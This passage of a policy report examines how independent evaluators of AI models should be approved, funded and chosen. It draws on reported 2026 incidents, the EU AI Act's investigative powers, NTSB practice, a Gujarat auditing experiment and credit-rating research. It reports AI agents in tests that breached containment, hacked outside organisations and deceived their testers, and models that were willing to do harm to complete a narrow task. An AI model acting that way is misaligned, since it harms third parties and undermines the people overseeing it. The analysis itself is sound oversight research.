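4. The approving body removes an evaluator that conceals an incident or destroys evidence.
5. A suspended evaluator returns after passing a new containment test, and the public list shows the dates of the suspension and the return.

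The companies followed part of the first rule voluntarily. Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models. Irregular cut off internet access for the models it tests, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). By the end of August, Anthropic had resumed outside tests under its new practices, but it reported no independent check of its partners' containment.

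### When an evaluator should stand aside

An evaluator should not investigate an incident or take part in any later review of the remedy if it designed or ran the test, supplied the environment, or approved the containment that failed. It should still hand over its records, as should an embedded evaluator that missed a warning sign, and it should make its staff available for interview.

The Irregular cases came close to breaking this rule. Anthropic reviewed its incidents jointly with Irregular, and OpenAI relied on Irregular's investigation for its account of the damage. Irregular had to help because it knew the environment best, but it also had a reason to find little damage. Both developers had a reason to blame the environment instead of their models.

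Anthropic revised its explanation after about a month. On 30 July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. On 31 August it also blamed two alignment problems. Its models may have explained away signs that the internet was real, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. The revision is to Anthropic's credit, but an independent investigator would have had less reason to favour the first explanation. Anthropic has said it plans a review by METR with access to all the transcripts.

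The approving body should decide who stands aside, because neither the evaluator nor the developer is neutral. It should also consider whether a replacement competes with the evaluator under investigation. Another testing firm would understand the technical failure well, but it might win Irregular's clients if its findings were harsh.

### Would strict rules punish the wrong firms?

Evaluators that run the hardest tests will probably have the most accidents, because they run the most capable models many thousands of times with safeguards off. Counting accidents would therefore favour an evaluator that only sends questions to a chatbot. Accident rates can also mislead. Unsanctioned actions occurred in about 8% of AISI's runs and, by Irregular's own estimate, in less than 0.01% of its advanced simulations. But AISI detected the activity within about three days and published a detailed report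 a week later, while Irregular missed its first known breach for about three months and has never published a total. A scheme that judged evaluators by how they detect and report accidents would correctly rate AISI higher.

Testing models is difficult, but a first failure that a routine check would have caught deserves less leniency than one that was hard to anticipate. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Semafor that keeping models off the internet during tests is a matter of "basic control measures". Matt Fredrikson, whose firm Gray Swan also tests models, thinks the field probably needs new best practices. Both can be right because the failures differed. Irregular should have noticed an open connection, whereas AISI says its agents' deception went beyond anything it had anticipated.

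Automatic removal would also discourage evaluators from looking for old accidents. Anthropic found its breaches by searching records that nobody had asked it to search, and at least two of the victims did not know they had been breached. But leniency alone does not produce openness, since Google did not face automatic removal and still made no announcement. Evaluators need to know that they will keep most of their work if they report an accident promptly and lose all of it if they hide one.

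The worry about having too few evaluators is well founded. Removing Irregular in August would have deprived four large developers of the same testing firm at once. Barring every evaluator with a past accident from all investigations could be worse. If METR's fuller check of its own tests turned up a single breach, Anthropic and AISI would both lose the reviewer they had chosen, even though METR had no part in either incident. But because the four developers relied on one firm, a single misconfiguration reached all of them. Approving more firms for this kind of test would limit the damage from the next mistake and make it easier to suspend the firm that made it.

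## Investigators chosen by a public authority

Besides telling a conflicted evaluator to stand aside, a public authority can choose the investigator itself and order the company to cooperate. The European Commission gained this power over general-purpose AI models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, in August 2026. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has investigated air crashes with similar powers for decades. The NTSB usually sends people to a major crash within hours, but by late November the Commission did not appear to have appointed anyone to investigate an AI incident.

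### The EU's scientific panel

The AI Act set up a scientific panel to help the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. The panel advises on systemic risks (risks of large-scale harm), model classification and evaluation methods, according to *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, an overview by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI.

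The panel's strongest power is the qualified alert. If it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, it can send the AI Office a reasoned account of the facts. The Commission may then question the company or evaluate the model, but it doesn't have to. The panel cannot appoint an investigator or demand records itself, although it can ask the Commission to request information.

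An alert could still save time. The Commission can normally evaluate a model for compliance with the law only after it has asked the company for information and received insufficient answers. It can skip that step when it investigates a systemic risk, particularly after an alert.

The European Commission's *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025) invited applications for 60 places in June 2025, and the Commission appointed the members 350 days later, on 1 June 2026. Choosing one investigator should be much faster than choosing 60 advisers, but a public body that starts its search after an incident will probably lose some of the evidence.

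The panel has relevant skills. Corriere Comunicazioni's *AI Act, enforcement affidato agli esperti* lists among its members Miles Brundage, Apollo Research head Marius Hobbhahn, and Hjalmar Wijk, one of METR's investigators in the Hugging Face case. Members serve in a personal capacity for renewable two-year terms.

Panel members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one during their term, and their declarations of interest are public, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. The ban clearly excludes a paid OpenAI consultant, but it is less clear how it applies to Hobbhahn, whose organisation signed an agreement with OpenAI in November. The public declarations at least let outsiders see such ties.

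### Appointing experts and demanding access

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives the Commission three ways to find experts who will evaluate a model on its behalf:

1. It can publish an open call, put suitable candidates on a standing list, and later choose from the list without another selection procedure.
2. It can appoint members of the scientific panel directly.
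3. It can hire experts through the EU's ordinary procurement rules.

The standing list would be a form of pre-qualification, but the regulation does not require the Commission to create one, and it does not appear to have done so. Until it does, appointing a panel member is probably the quickest option. But the Commission recruited the panel mainly to give scientific advice, and nobody has tested whether its members can reconstruct an incident from incomplete logs.

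When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources that the expert shares with a provider. It must also consider contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months, and any earlier work for the Commission. None of these factors automatically disqualifies an expert. The Commission could therefore appoint METR despite its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. This flexibility is sensible while there are so few evaluators, but it lets the Commission overlook a serious conflict of interest if it is in a hurry.

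The company can object to the Commission's choice. If the objection concerns the expert's qualifications or independence, the Commission may end the appointment only if the company's evidence "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert fails the legal criteria. The Commission must also assess the expert's security arrangements before the appointment, and it may dismiss an expert who stops protecting confidential information.

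The access rules are much stronger than the terms METR and Redwood had at OpenAI. The Commission can demand a model's weights, its source code and access to the computers that run it. Its experts can inspect and change the state of the system while they use it, and can have the same access as the company's employees. The Commission sets a deadline for each demand, and the company may not impose technical limits that materially impede the work. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

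In comments on the draft rules, the Future of Life Institute (2026) argued that listing these forms of access would help the Commission detect systemic risks. The list would be just as useful after an incident. If a company locked away the model involved, as OpenAI did, the Commission could order the company to make it available in a secure environment, provided the AI Act covers the model.

The rules are about evaluating models, so they are less suitable for reconstructing an incident. The articles on access do not mention interviews with staff, which METR and Redwood relied on, or a duty to preserve logs once an incident is detected. The Commission can request documents under a separate power, but that would not recover logs the company has already deleted.

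The Commission can also make a company switch off any logging of the Commission's access. This is useful in an ordinary evaluation, because a company that saw the tests could train its model to pass them. During an investigation, though, the experts would need to keep a complete log of their own. Otherwise the company could claim that they had altered the evidence, and the experts would have no records to disprove it.

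### The Code of Practice

Companies still choose most external evaluators in the EU themselves. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, explains how companies can meet their obligations under the AI Act. It isn't legally binding, but companies can rely on it to demonstrate compliance until formal standards are ready, according to the Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Code.

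Under the Code, developers of models with systemic risk should use independent external evaluators as well as their own staff. The evaluators need significant expertise in the risk they are assessing, as well as technical skill and experience in evaluating models. They must also have suitable security arrangements and agree to protect confidential information. A developer does not need external evaluators if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. The Code gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of an adequate search.

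A public list of qualified evaluators would make the second exemption harder to abuse, and the AI Office has started work that could lead to one. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the Office presented a proposed scoring system at a workshop with experts from 19 organisations on 15 July 2026. The system would score evaluators on their qualifications and independence, including freedom from a developer's financial, managerial and operational influence. The Office published a report on the workshop in October but says its views may change.

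If the Office later scores real evaluators, the Commission could use the results to fill its standing list, but incident work would need a separate test.

The Code also sets deadlines for companies to report serious incidents to the AI Office. Each deadline runs from the day the company learns that its model was involved.

| Serious incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
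| Serious cyber security breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

If the incident continues, the company must send an update at least every four weeks. Its final report is due within 60 days of resolving the incident.

If these deadlines had applied to the Hugging Face attack as a cyber security breach, OpenAI's first report would have been due on 25 July, five days after it recognised its agents' role. OpenAI appears to have reported well before then. According to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026), a Commission official said both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported their incidents before the public heard about them.

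However, fast reports did not give the Commission a complete picture. In November, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said her officials had received incident reports but lacked an overall view and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). A reporting deadline does not help when a company has not noticed the incident.

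### What the Commission did after the Hugging Face attack

Before August, the Commission could access the most advanced models only if their developers agreed. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber. Anthropic had not made a similar offer for its Mythos model after four or five meetings, and the UK AI Security Institute was the only authority that had tested Mythos directly.

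| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since OpenAI made the connection |
|---|---|---|
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the break-in | 0 |
| 29 July | METR and Redwood start work at OpenAI | 9 |
| 2 August | The AI Office's enforcement powers begin | 13 |
| 10 August | The rules on experts and access enter into force | 21 |
| 26 August | METR and Redwood publish their findings | 37 |
| 29 August | The AI Office sends its first formal information requests to AI companies | 40 |
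| 9 October | The scientific panel holds a special meeting with Virkkunen | 81 |
| 6 November | The AI Office sends OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about the incidents | 109 |
| 23 November | The panel holds its second regular meeting | 126 |

The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* gives the date for the rules on experts. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the dates for the AI Office's powers and its first requests, which covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models in use.

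The panel helped write the later questions. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the Office asked the two companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, including whether it affected the EU and what they had changed in response. The question about changes is valuable because the METR and Redwood investigation excluded the remedy, but the companies provide all the answers. The Commission's account of the panel's work, published on 25 November, mentions neither a qualified alert nor the appointment of an expert.

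Some of this delay was unavoidable, since METR and Redwood were inside OpenAI before the Commission had any power to send someone. Virkkunen also told journalists that information requests always come first and that an investigation could follow. That order is reasonable for checking whether a company complies with the law, but after an incident it leaves the company in charge of the evidence for months, and questions sent on day 109 can recover only what the company decided to keep.

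The Commission may have been cautious because its authority over these incidents is uncertain. The AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that experts therefore think the Act does not apply. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that it does apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market.

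The official's interpretation fits the purpose of the law, since a test that harms an outside company is more than a test, but no court appears to have ruled on it. The Commission probably has a stronger case over GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, than over the unreleased model behind most of the attack. If a court rejected the interpretation, the Commission could lose access to the evidence it would need most.

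### How the NTSB investigates a crash

The mandate of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) covers civil air accidents in the United States, including those on test flights, so its investigators do not have to wait for a legal argument about whether the aircraft was on the market. The NTSB is an independent federal agency. The president nominates its five board members, and the Senate confirms them.

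The agency keeps a "Go Team" ready to travel. Its members take turns on call, and an investigator-in-charge leads specialists in areas such as engines, aircraft structures, air traffic control and human performance. They are federal employees, so nobody has to negotiate a contract or a confidentiality agreement with the airline while evidence is being lost.

Federal law lets the investigators enter the site, examine the wreckage, test parts and inspect company records. The board can issue subpoenas for documents and testimony and ask a court to enforce them. These powers let the investigators decide the scope of the inquiry, so an airline cannot limit it to a single week or exclude its training programme.

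Investigators still need the manufacturer's help, because it knows the aircraft best. Under the party system, the NTSB invites companies and other organisations with relevant technical knowledge to take part. They may send engineers, pilots or mechanics, but not lawyers or insurers. Their staff work under the investigator-in-charge and may not release information about the investigation without permission. The parties can submit proposed findings, but NTSB staff write the analysis and the board adopts the final report.

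An AI version would have let OpenAI's engineers extract transcripts and explain how its systems worked, but OpenAI would not have controlled the scope of the investigation. This arrangement carries a risk because manufacturers help gather facts that may later embarrass them. It works best when the agency has enough experts of its own to notice a misleading explanation, and an AI agency might not have enough.

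The NTSB does not decide who is legally liable. US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, although its investigators' factual records can be used. Keeping investigations separate from liability gives employees somewhat less reason to hide mistakes. The agency also cannot make rules, so it sends recommendations to the aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must respond but can refuse to adopt them. Because the NTSB is not the regulator, it can criticise the FAA's supervision without criticising its own work.

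The AI Office, by contrast, supervises companies, investigates them and helps to enforce fines. An engineer who admits a mistake to its experts may be helping the Commission penalise her employer. The Office would also have an interest in the investigation's findings if it had missed a company's failure by acting too slowly.

### A missing door plug

The NTSB's investigation of Alaska Airlines Flight 1282 shows how these powers work and where they fall short. On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit came off the Boeing 737 shortly after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. An NTSB team arrived the next day.

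Some evidence was already gone. The cockpit voice recorder kept only the latest two hours of sound, and nobody had switched it off in time. Investigators also wanted to know who had removed and refitted the panel at Boeing's factory. The NTSB could demand documents, but Boeing could not find any record of the work, and newer footage had overwritten its security video.

The board published its preliminary report on 6 February, 32 days after the accident, and stated that four bolts that should have held the panel in place were missing. It adopted its final conclusions on 24 June 2025, 536 days after the accident. It blamed Boeing's training, guidance and oversight of factory workers, and found that the FAA's ineffective supervision had contributed.

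These times are typical. The NTSB usually publishes a preliminary report, without a finding on the cause, in about 30 days and a final report in 12 to 24 months. METR and Redwood took 37 days, close to the time for a preliminary report, but they examined far fewer questions than a full inquiry would. An AI developer may replace a model several times in the 18 months that a full inquiry can take. The preliminary report would therefore be the more useful part to copy, as long as the investigators stated clearly what they did not yet know.

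In June 2024, the NTSB said Boeing had broken the party system's rules by giving journalists non-public information about the investigation. Boeing remained a party but lost access to the information the agency was producing. METR had no comparable sanction in the Hugging Face case because OpenAI controlled METR's access.

### Proposals for an AI investigation agency

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a US scheme based partly on the NTSB and the FAA. Before releasing an advanced system, a company would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the system does not pose an unacceptable risk to national security. An incident would be any event that weakens a claim in that argument.

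Suppose a company claims that its model cannot help someone without security training break into a realistic computer network. If a customer without that training then uses the model to do so in a harmless exercise, the company would have to report it. The definition therefore covers near-misses as well as disasters, as aviation reporting rules do. Its weakness is that the company writes the claims, and vague claims are hard to contradict, so someone else would have to review the case before release.

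The company would notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. The agency would help contain it if necessary and then investigate the cause, with extensive black-box access, some white-box access and the relevant documents. It could require every relevant developer to fix the weaknesses it found, including those yet to have an incident.

This last power would spread lessons faster than the NTSB's recommendations do, but it would give one agency the jobs that US law divides between the NTSB and the FAA. A company might be less open with investigators who could impose expensive changes, and the agency might hesitate to report that one of its earlier requirements had failed. Splitting the jobs between two agencies would avoid these problems, but both agencies would need experts who are hard to find.

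Ortega's proposal covers incidents that involve publicly deployed systems and threaten national security. It would not have covered most of the Hugging Face attack, because the main model was unreleased. An agency designed after July 2026 should also cover models that companies are testing or using internally. Ortega works for Apollo Research, which such an agency might hire, but the proposal puts the government in charge of investigations and does not require it to hire Apollo.

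### Private auditors appointed by a public body

A government could also keep the power to investigate and borrow some of the investigators from outside. *Public vs Private Bodies*, a 2024 paper by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compared nine auditing regimes, eight in the United States and one in the EU for large online platforms. The cases included aircraft certification, cyber security at nuclear plants, medical software, radio devices and the accounts of listed companies.

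Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where the risks were severe or uncertain, the information was sensitive, and a few companies dominated the market. Nuclear cyber security and aviation were the clearest examples. Private auditors did most of the auditing of company accounts and radio devices, where far more audits were needed and the possible harm was lower.

Stein and colleagues distinguish auditors that a company chooses from those that a public body appoints. An auditor chosen by the company has reason to be lenient, because it hopes to be hired again. If a public body chooses, the same hope gives the auditor a reason to do good work. The public body could also draw names at random, so that no one could lobby for a particular auditor.

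For advanced AI, they recommend that public bodies take part directly in grey-box and white-box evaluations of critical risks. Private firms could handle governance audits, security audits and simpler black-box tests under public supervision. To cope with sudden demand, the public body could keep a pool of accredited experts from universities and companies. Framework agreements between these experts and the state would settle pay and confidentiality in advance, so that experts could be appointed faster. The state's legal powers would secure access.

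The study is better evidence of how governments divide this work than of which division produces good audits, because Stein and colleagues did not measure effectiveness. They also used rough proxies, such as counting Google News results to measure public concern and using the length of technical standards to measure uncertainty about risk. With only nine cases, the pattern could partly reflect history or politics. Their argument about incentives is more persuasive because it does not depend on the proxies.

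By one estimate, a large jurisdiction would need hundreds of staff to audit advanced AI, and examining a single threat could take up to a dozen people. Post-incident investigations alone would need fewer people. If 12 people spent three months on each of ten serious incidents a year, the work would take 30 person-years.

Incidents can come in clusters, though. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute all disclosed incidents in a little over two weeks in July and August 2026. At 12 people per investigation, investigating all four at once would have required 48 people. A permanent team of 30 with a pool of outside experts could handle this more cheaply than an agency employing 48 people all year. The outside experts would need to practice with the permanent team between incidents, or they would spend the first days of an investigation learning its procedures.

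### Does legal access matter more than a list?

In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI quickly found competent investigators without a list but then limited what they could examine. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) argues that supervisory authorities and independent evaluators need enforceable access to the evidence that would justify stopping a dangerous system. Perez surveyed 40 AI governance instruments in the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam and found that none fully specified what companies must preserve when they stop such a system.

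The best counterexample is the Commission, which since August has had stronger access rights than METR ever had at OpenAI but appears to have sent nobody. The power to demand a model's weights doesn't help much until an authority has chosen someone who knows what to do with them. A standing list of qualified investigators would address this, and the regulation already allows one.

Expertise is the hardest thing for a public authority to acquire. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt argue in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that effective oversight of AI agents requires deep technical knowledge and costly investment that governments currently struggle to provide. The Commission's panel eases the shortage, but many of its best-qualified members come from the same small group of evaluators the companies use. If METR and Apollo both had conflicts of interest over an OpenAI incident, the Commission would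 have to choose investigators from much further down its list.

Public appointments are also open to political pressure. In May 2025, President Trump removed the NTSB's vice chairman, Alvin Brown, before his term had ended. A government that wanted to protect a favoured company, or punish one it disliked, could influence an investigation by choosing or removing the people who run it. Fixed terms help only if governments respect them. A rule that requires an investigation above a certain level of harm would be harder to manipulate than a case-by-case decision.

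Governments can be secretive too. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Perez notes that the government cited a method of bypassing the models' safeguards but disclosed no specific national security finding. Anthropic objected that the weakness was narrow and already known. Outsiders had little evidence to judge either side's position, and a public investigator who reported only to the government would not have given them any more.

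The NTSB deals with this by publishing its reports and opening much of its evidence to the public. The EU's rules require appointed experts to protect confidential information but give them no right to publish their findings. An expert with full access to OpenAI's systems might therefore tell the public less than METR did with six days and a restricted scope. The Commission could correct this by making each appointment require a public report within a fixed time, with a confidential annex for trade secrets and dangerous technical details.

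## Who chooses and pays the auditor

Unless a public authority steps in, the company under investigation usually picks the investigator and often pays for the work. Approving evaluators in advance is supposed to limit the harm from this conflict of interest, because an approved evaluator has a credential to lose. The best test of that idea comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where certified auditors measured pollution at the factories that hired them. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment there that changed who chose the auditors, who paid them and who checked their work.

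### Certified auditors in Gujarat

In 1996, Gujarat's High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid a private audit firm. The firm's staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons, sampled waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

To qualify, each four-person audit team needed degrees in environmental engineering, chemical engineering, chemistry and biology, and the regulator recertified it every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row. Auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certificates. These conditions were stricter than those for joining California's new register.

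They still failed to produce reliable audits. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000 rupees (about $800), but plants reported paying an average of about 24,000. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, and some auditors were probably inventing readings at those prices.

The experiment covered 473 plants in and around Ahmedabad and Surat. Starting in 2009, the researchers randomly assigned half the plants to a new system.

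| | Ordinary system | Changed system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
| Pay | The plant negotiated a fee, about 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees on average, from a central pool |
| Checks | Very few | Engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of readings without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Higher pay for accurate auditors, in the second year only |

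To set the accuracy pay, the researchers subtracted the college's reading from the auditor's for each pollutant and divided the result by the standard deviation of the colleges' readings. They averaged these differences separately for water and air, then averaged the two results. An auditor whose readings matched the colleges' exactly would score zero. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept average pay at 45,000.

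Near the end of the second year, the colleges also measured pollution at a sample of plants under the ordinary system. The auditors there did not expect checks, so the researchers could see how accurate the usual reports were.

### False reports and emissions

Under the ordinary system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. They tended to choose figures just below it, probably because a very low reading attracts more attention. For particulate matter (soot and dust), 73% of their readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit. The colleges found 19% in that range and 59% above the limit.

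The changed system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but auditors still reported 39% of particulate readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% when the colleges measured.

The most important result for pre-qualification comes from audit firms that worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal at a plant assigned to them than at a plant that had hired them. They had the same certificates in both places, so certification alone had not kept them honest.

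That comparison uses only the auditors' own reports. When Duflo and colleagues also subtracted the colleges' readings, the result for these firms was in the same direction but less certain. If the changed system had made no difference, a gap that large would still occur by chance about one time in eight.

Plants also polluted less once their auditors became more accurate. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the changed system than under the ordinary one. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the four researchers' own research network, puts the reduction at 28%.

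Water pollution accounted for most of this average, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants under the ordinary system also contributed, and capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves the estimate. The researchers had good reason to think those readings were real, because the same plants had bad records and high readings for other pollutants. But the share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could also be due to chance.

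The plants responded to the regulator's actual penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% when it was less than 1.5 times the limit. The dirtiest plants therefore had the most to fear from an honest report, and they were the ones that reduced pollution. Similarly, an honest report on an AI incident will change little unless someone with power over the developer acts on it.

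### Which change made the difference?

The experiment cannot separate the effects of random assignment, central payment, re-measurement and pay for accuracy, because the same plants received all four. Testing each change separately would have required many more plants.

The accuracy bonuses started a year later than the other changes. When they began, the pollution that auditors reported at the affected plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend, with no similar jump elsewhere. This suggests that the bonuses helped, but the researchers did not randomise when the bonuses started, so something else that changed at those plants that year could explain the jump. There is also tentative evidence that re-measurement helped. Auditors whose work the colleges had recently checked reported more accurately at plants under the ordinary system, perhaps because they now expected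 checks there too.

Evidence from firms that worked under both systems helps show that the improvement did not come simply from better auditors joining the new scheme. It also helps rule out the possibility that the extra income made firms more careful in general, because the same firms had that income when they reported on other plants.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Without checks, auditors could collect the higher fee and still invent readings. With checks alone, auditors would still have a reason to seek a reputation for leniency, because plants would still hire them. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of taking samples. This reasoning is sensible, but the experiment did not test it.

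Gujarat later adopted part of the package. The regulator approved random assignment, fixed fees and re-measurement in 2012, but needed the High Court's permission and started only in 2015. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither they nor officials can influence the choice. But *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), by 3ie, a nonprofit that helped fund the experiment, found that on-site re-measurement had still not begun. The 80% reduction is therefore not a reliable guide to the effect of the state's reform.

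Regulators in Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered similar reforms but did not adopt them. 3ie notes that, unlike Gujarat, neither state already had a system of third-party auditors. An authority can assign auditors at random only if it has a list of people who can do the job, and pre-qualification provides that list.

### Rating agencies and the companies that pay them

Credit rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. In 1975, the US Securities and Exchange Commission began relying on the ratings of agencies it officially recognised, although its staff disagreed about whether to endorse agencies that borrowers paid. Borrowers still pay for most of the major agencies' ratings.

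Standard & Poor's (S&P) provides an unusually good test of whether it matters who pays for a rating, because it charged investors until July 1974 and then began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Moody's had made the same change four years earlier. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's before S&P made the change, and rose to match Moody's afterward.

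The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category, which reduced a bond's interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points and saved a typical issuer $51,000 a year in 1974. The published paper, *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (2012), adds that S&P raised its ratings only for bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality. A change in method unrelated to payment would probably have affected other bonds too, so this pattern is good evidence that payment influenced the ratings. But the study does not show that the earlier ratings were more accurate, since S&P could have been too strict before 1974.

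Qin and Zhou, in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, found that neither issuer-paid nor investor-paid ratings were generally better. They compared three agencies that issuers pay with Egan-Jones, which investors pay. S&P's ratings were stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones's, but Fitch's were less strict and no more accurate. The agencies differ in skill and resources, so the comparison is weaker evidence about the effect of payment than S&P's switch. But it does show that a skilled agency with a conflict of interest can outperform a more independent one.

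Lucas (2023) argues in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings* that removing the reason to inflate ratings does not by itself make them accurate. Independently funded AI investigators would still need a proficiency test, because a team with no stake in the outcome can still miss the cause of an incident.

Letting the borrower choose the agency causes a separate problem. According to *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?*, agencies that tend to favour a company are more likely to rate its new bonds. The pattern is strongest for bonds with only one rating, and the effects of shopping for ratings are greater for complex bonds. Companies also often delay less favourable ratings until after they have sold the bond. Published ratings could therefore be too generous even if every agency believed its own. An AI developer would benefit in the same way by choosing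 the evaluator with the most optimistic view of its models.

Investors partly correct for this. *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice* (Badoer, Demiroglu and James, 2019) found that investors demand higher interest when an issuer-paid rating is more favourable than an investor-paid one. They can do so because they have two ratings to compare. After an AI incident, the public may have only one outside report, and so no way to make a similar comparison.

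### Shares, fees and jobs in AI

Many people who could audit an advanced AI developer own shares in one. Brundage and colleagues worry that excluding them all would leave too few auditors. They would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit and make them disclose indirect holdings, such as shares held through an investment fund. Other members of the audit team could own shares if they disclosed them.

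This compromise suits a large audit, where a specialist might check one narrow question. It is too weak for a team of three, like the one that investigated the Hugging Face attack, because every member can shape the conclusions. In an investigation that small, the ban should cover everyone who drafts or approves the findings. Former employees of a private company may be unable to sell their shares quickly, so an approving body needs to know about those shares long before an incident.

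Brundage and colleagues say that no client should provide a material share of an audit firm's revenue. They cite limits used in other fields, 10% or 15% of annual fees, but do not set one for AI. If all its clients paid the same amount, a firm would need at least ten to meet the 10% limit and seven to meet the 15% limit. There may be too few frontier developers for several specialist firms to do this. Taking on other kinds of clients would be more practical, as would a higher limit. But a firm that earned 40% of its income from one developer would find it hard to publish a report that might end the relationship.

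Consulting work also ties auditors to the companies they audit. Brundage and colleagues would keep consulting strictly separate from auditing. Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron, an energy company it audited, and ignored signs of fraud before Enron collapsed in 2001.

Staff can also move between auditors and developers. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods in both directions, whereas California lets auditors discuss a job with a client as soon as the audit ends. A long ban on moves would make hiring harder, because probably only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluation of advanced AI. If a ban is too restrictive, a recent employee of the developer could do a specific technical task under someone else's direction. They could explain how a logging system stores its records, for example, but should not judge whether a former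 manager ignored a warning.

### Access and free computing

Fees are a smaller problem for evaluators such as METR, which usually refuses payment from AI companies. But METR has acknowledged that it depends on good relations with these companies, and a pooled fund would not change that dependence. Brundage and colleagues write that evaluators in general face the same pressure because the developer decides who gets access to its next model.

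One proposal is that auditors should draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without a good reason. In the Hugging Face case, for example, an auditor might have been able to treat an unjustified refusal to provide logs as evidence that the logs were unfavourable. This would put pressure on the developer only if the auditor did not fear losing future work.

A limit that counted only fees would exclude free computing power. METR used $400,000 worth of OpenAI credits. That was less than 1% of the $71 million in commitments it later announced, but it would be 20% of the budget of an evaluator with $2 million a year. An approving body should count free credits at their market price and publish the total.

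Developers can also shop for favourable terms. In Gujarat, plants could look for a cheap auditor who would report what they wanted. An AI evaluator that charges nothing can still attract developers by accepting a narrow scope or letting them approve the report's text. Competition among evaluators could then reduce what the public learns. Brundage and colleagues want standard contracts partly to prevent companies from shopping for lenient auditors. If every approved evaluator had to insist on the same minimum access and publication rights, a developer would gain nothing by looking for one that asked for less.

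### A common fund

In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose that the leading AI companies pay into a fund that would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Based on figures available in July 2025, that was about $10 million to $50 million per company, and capital spending has risen sharply since.

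A $10 million contribution would pay for up to ten of the moderate-assurance audits that Brundage and colleagues price at $1 million or more each. The fund could also keep investigators on call between incidents and buy computing power, so evaluators would not have to ask the company under investigation for credits.

Under the proposal, an independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could provide the initial funding. Assessors would need good security and a track record in red-teaming. They would have to rotate away from a company after a set period, and they would have a protected way to report interference.

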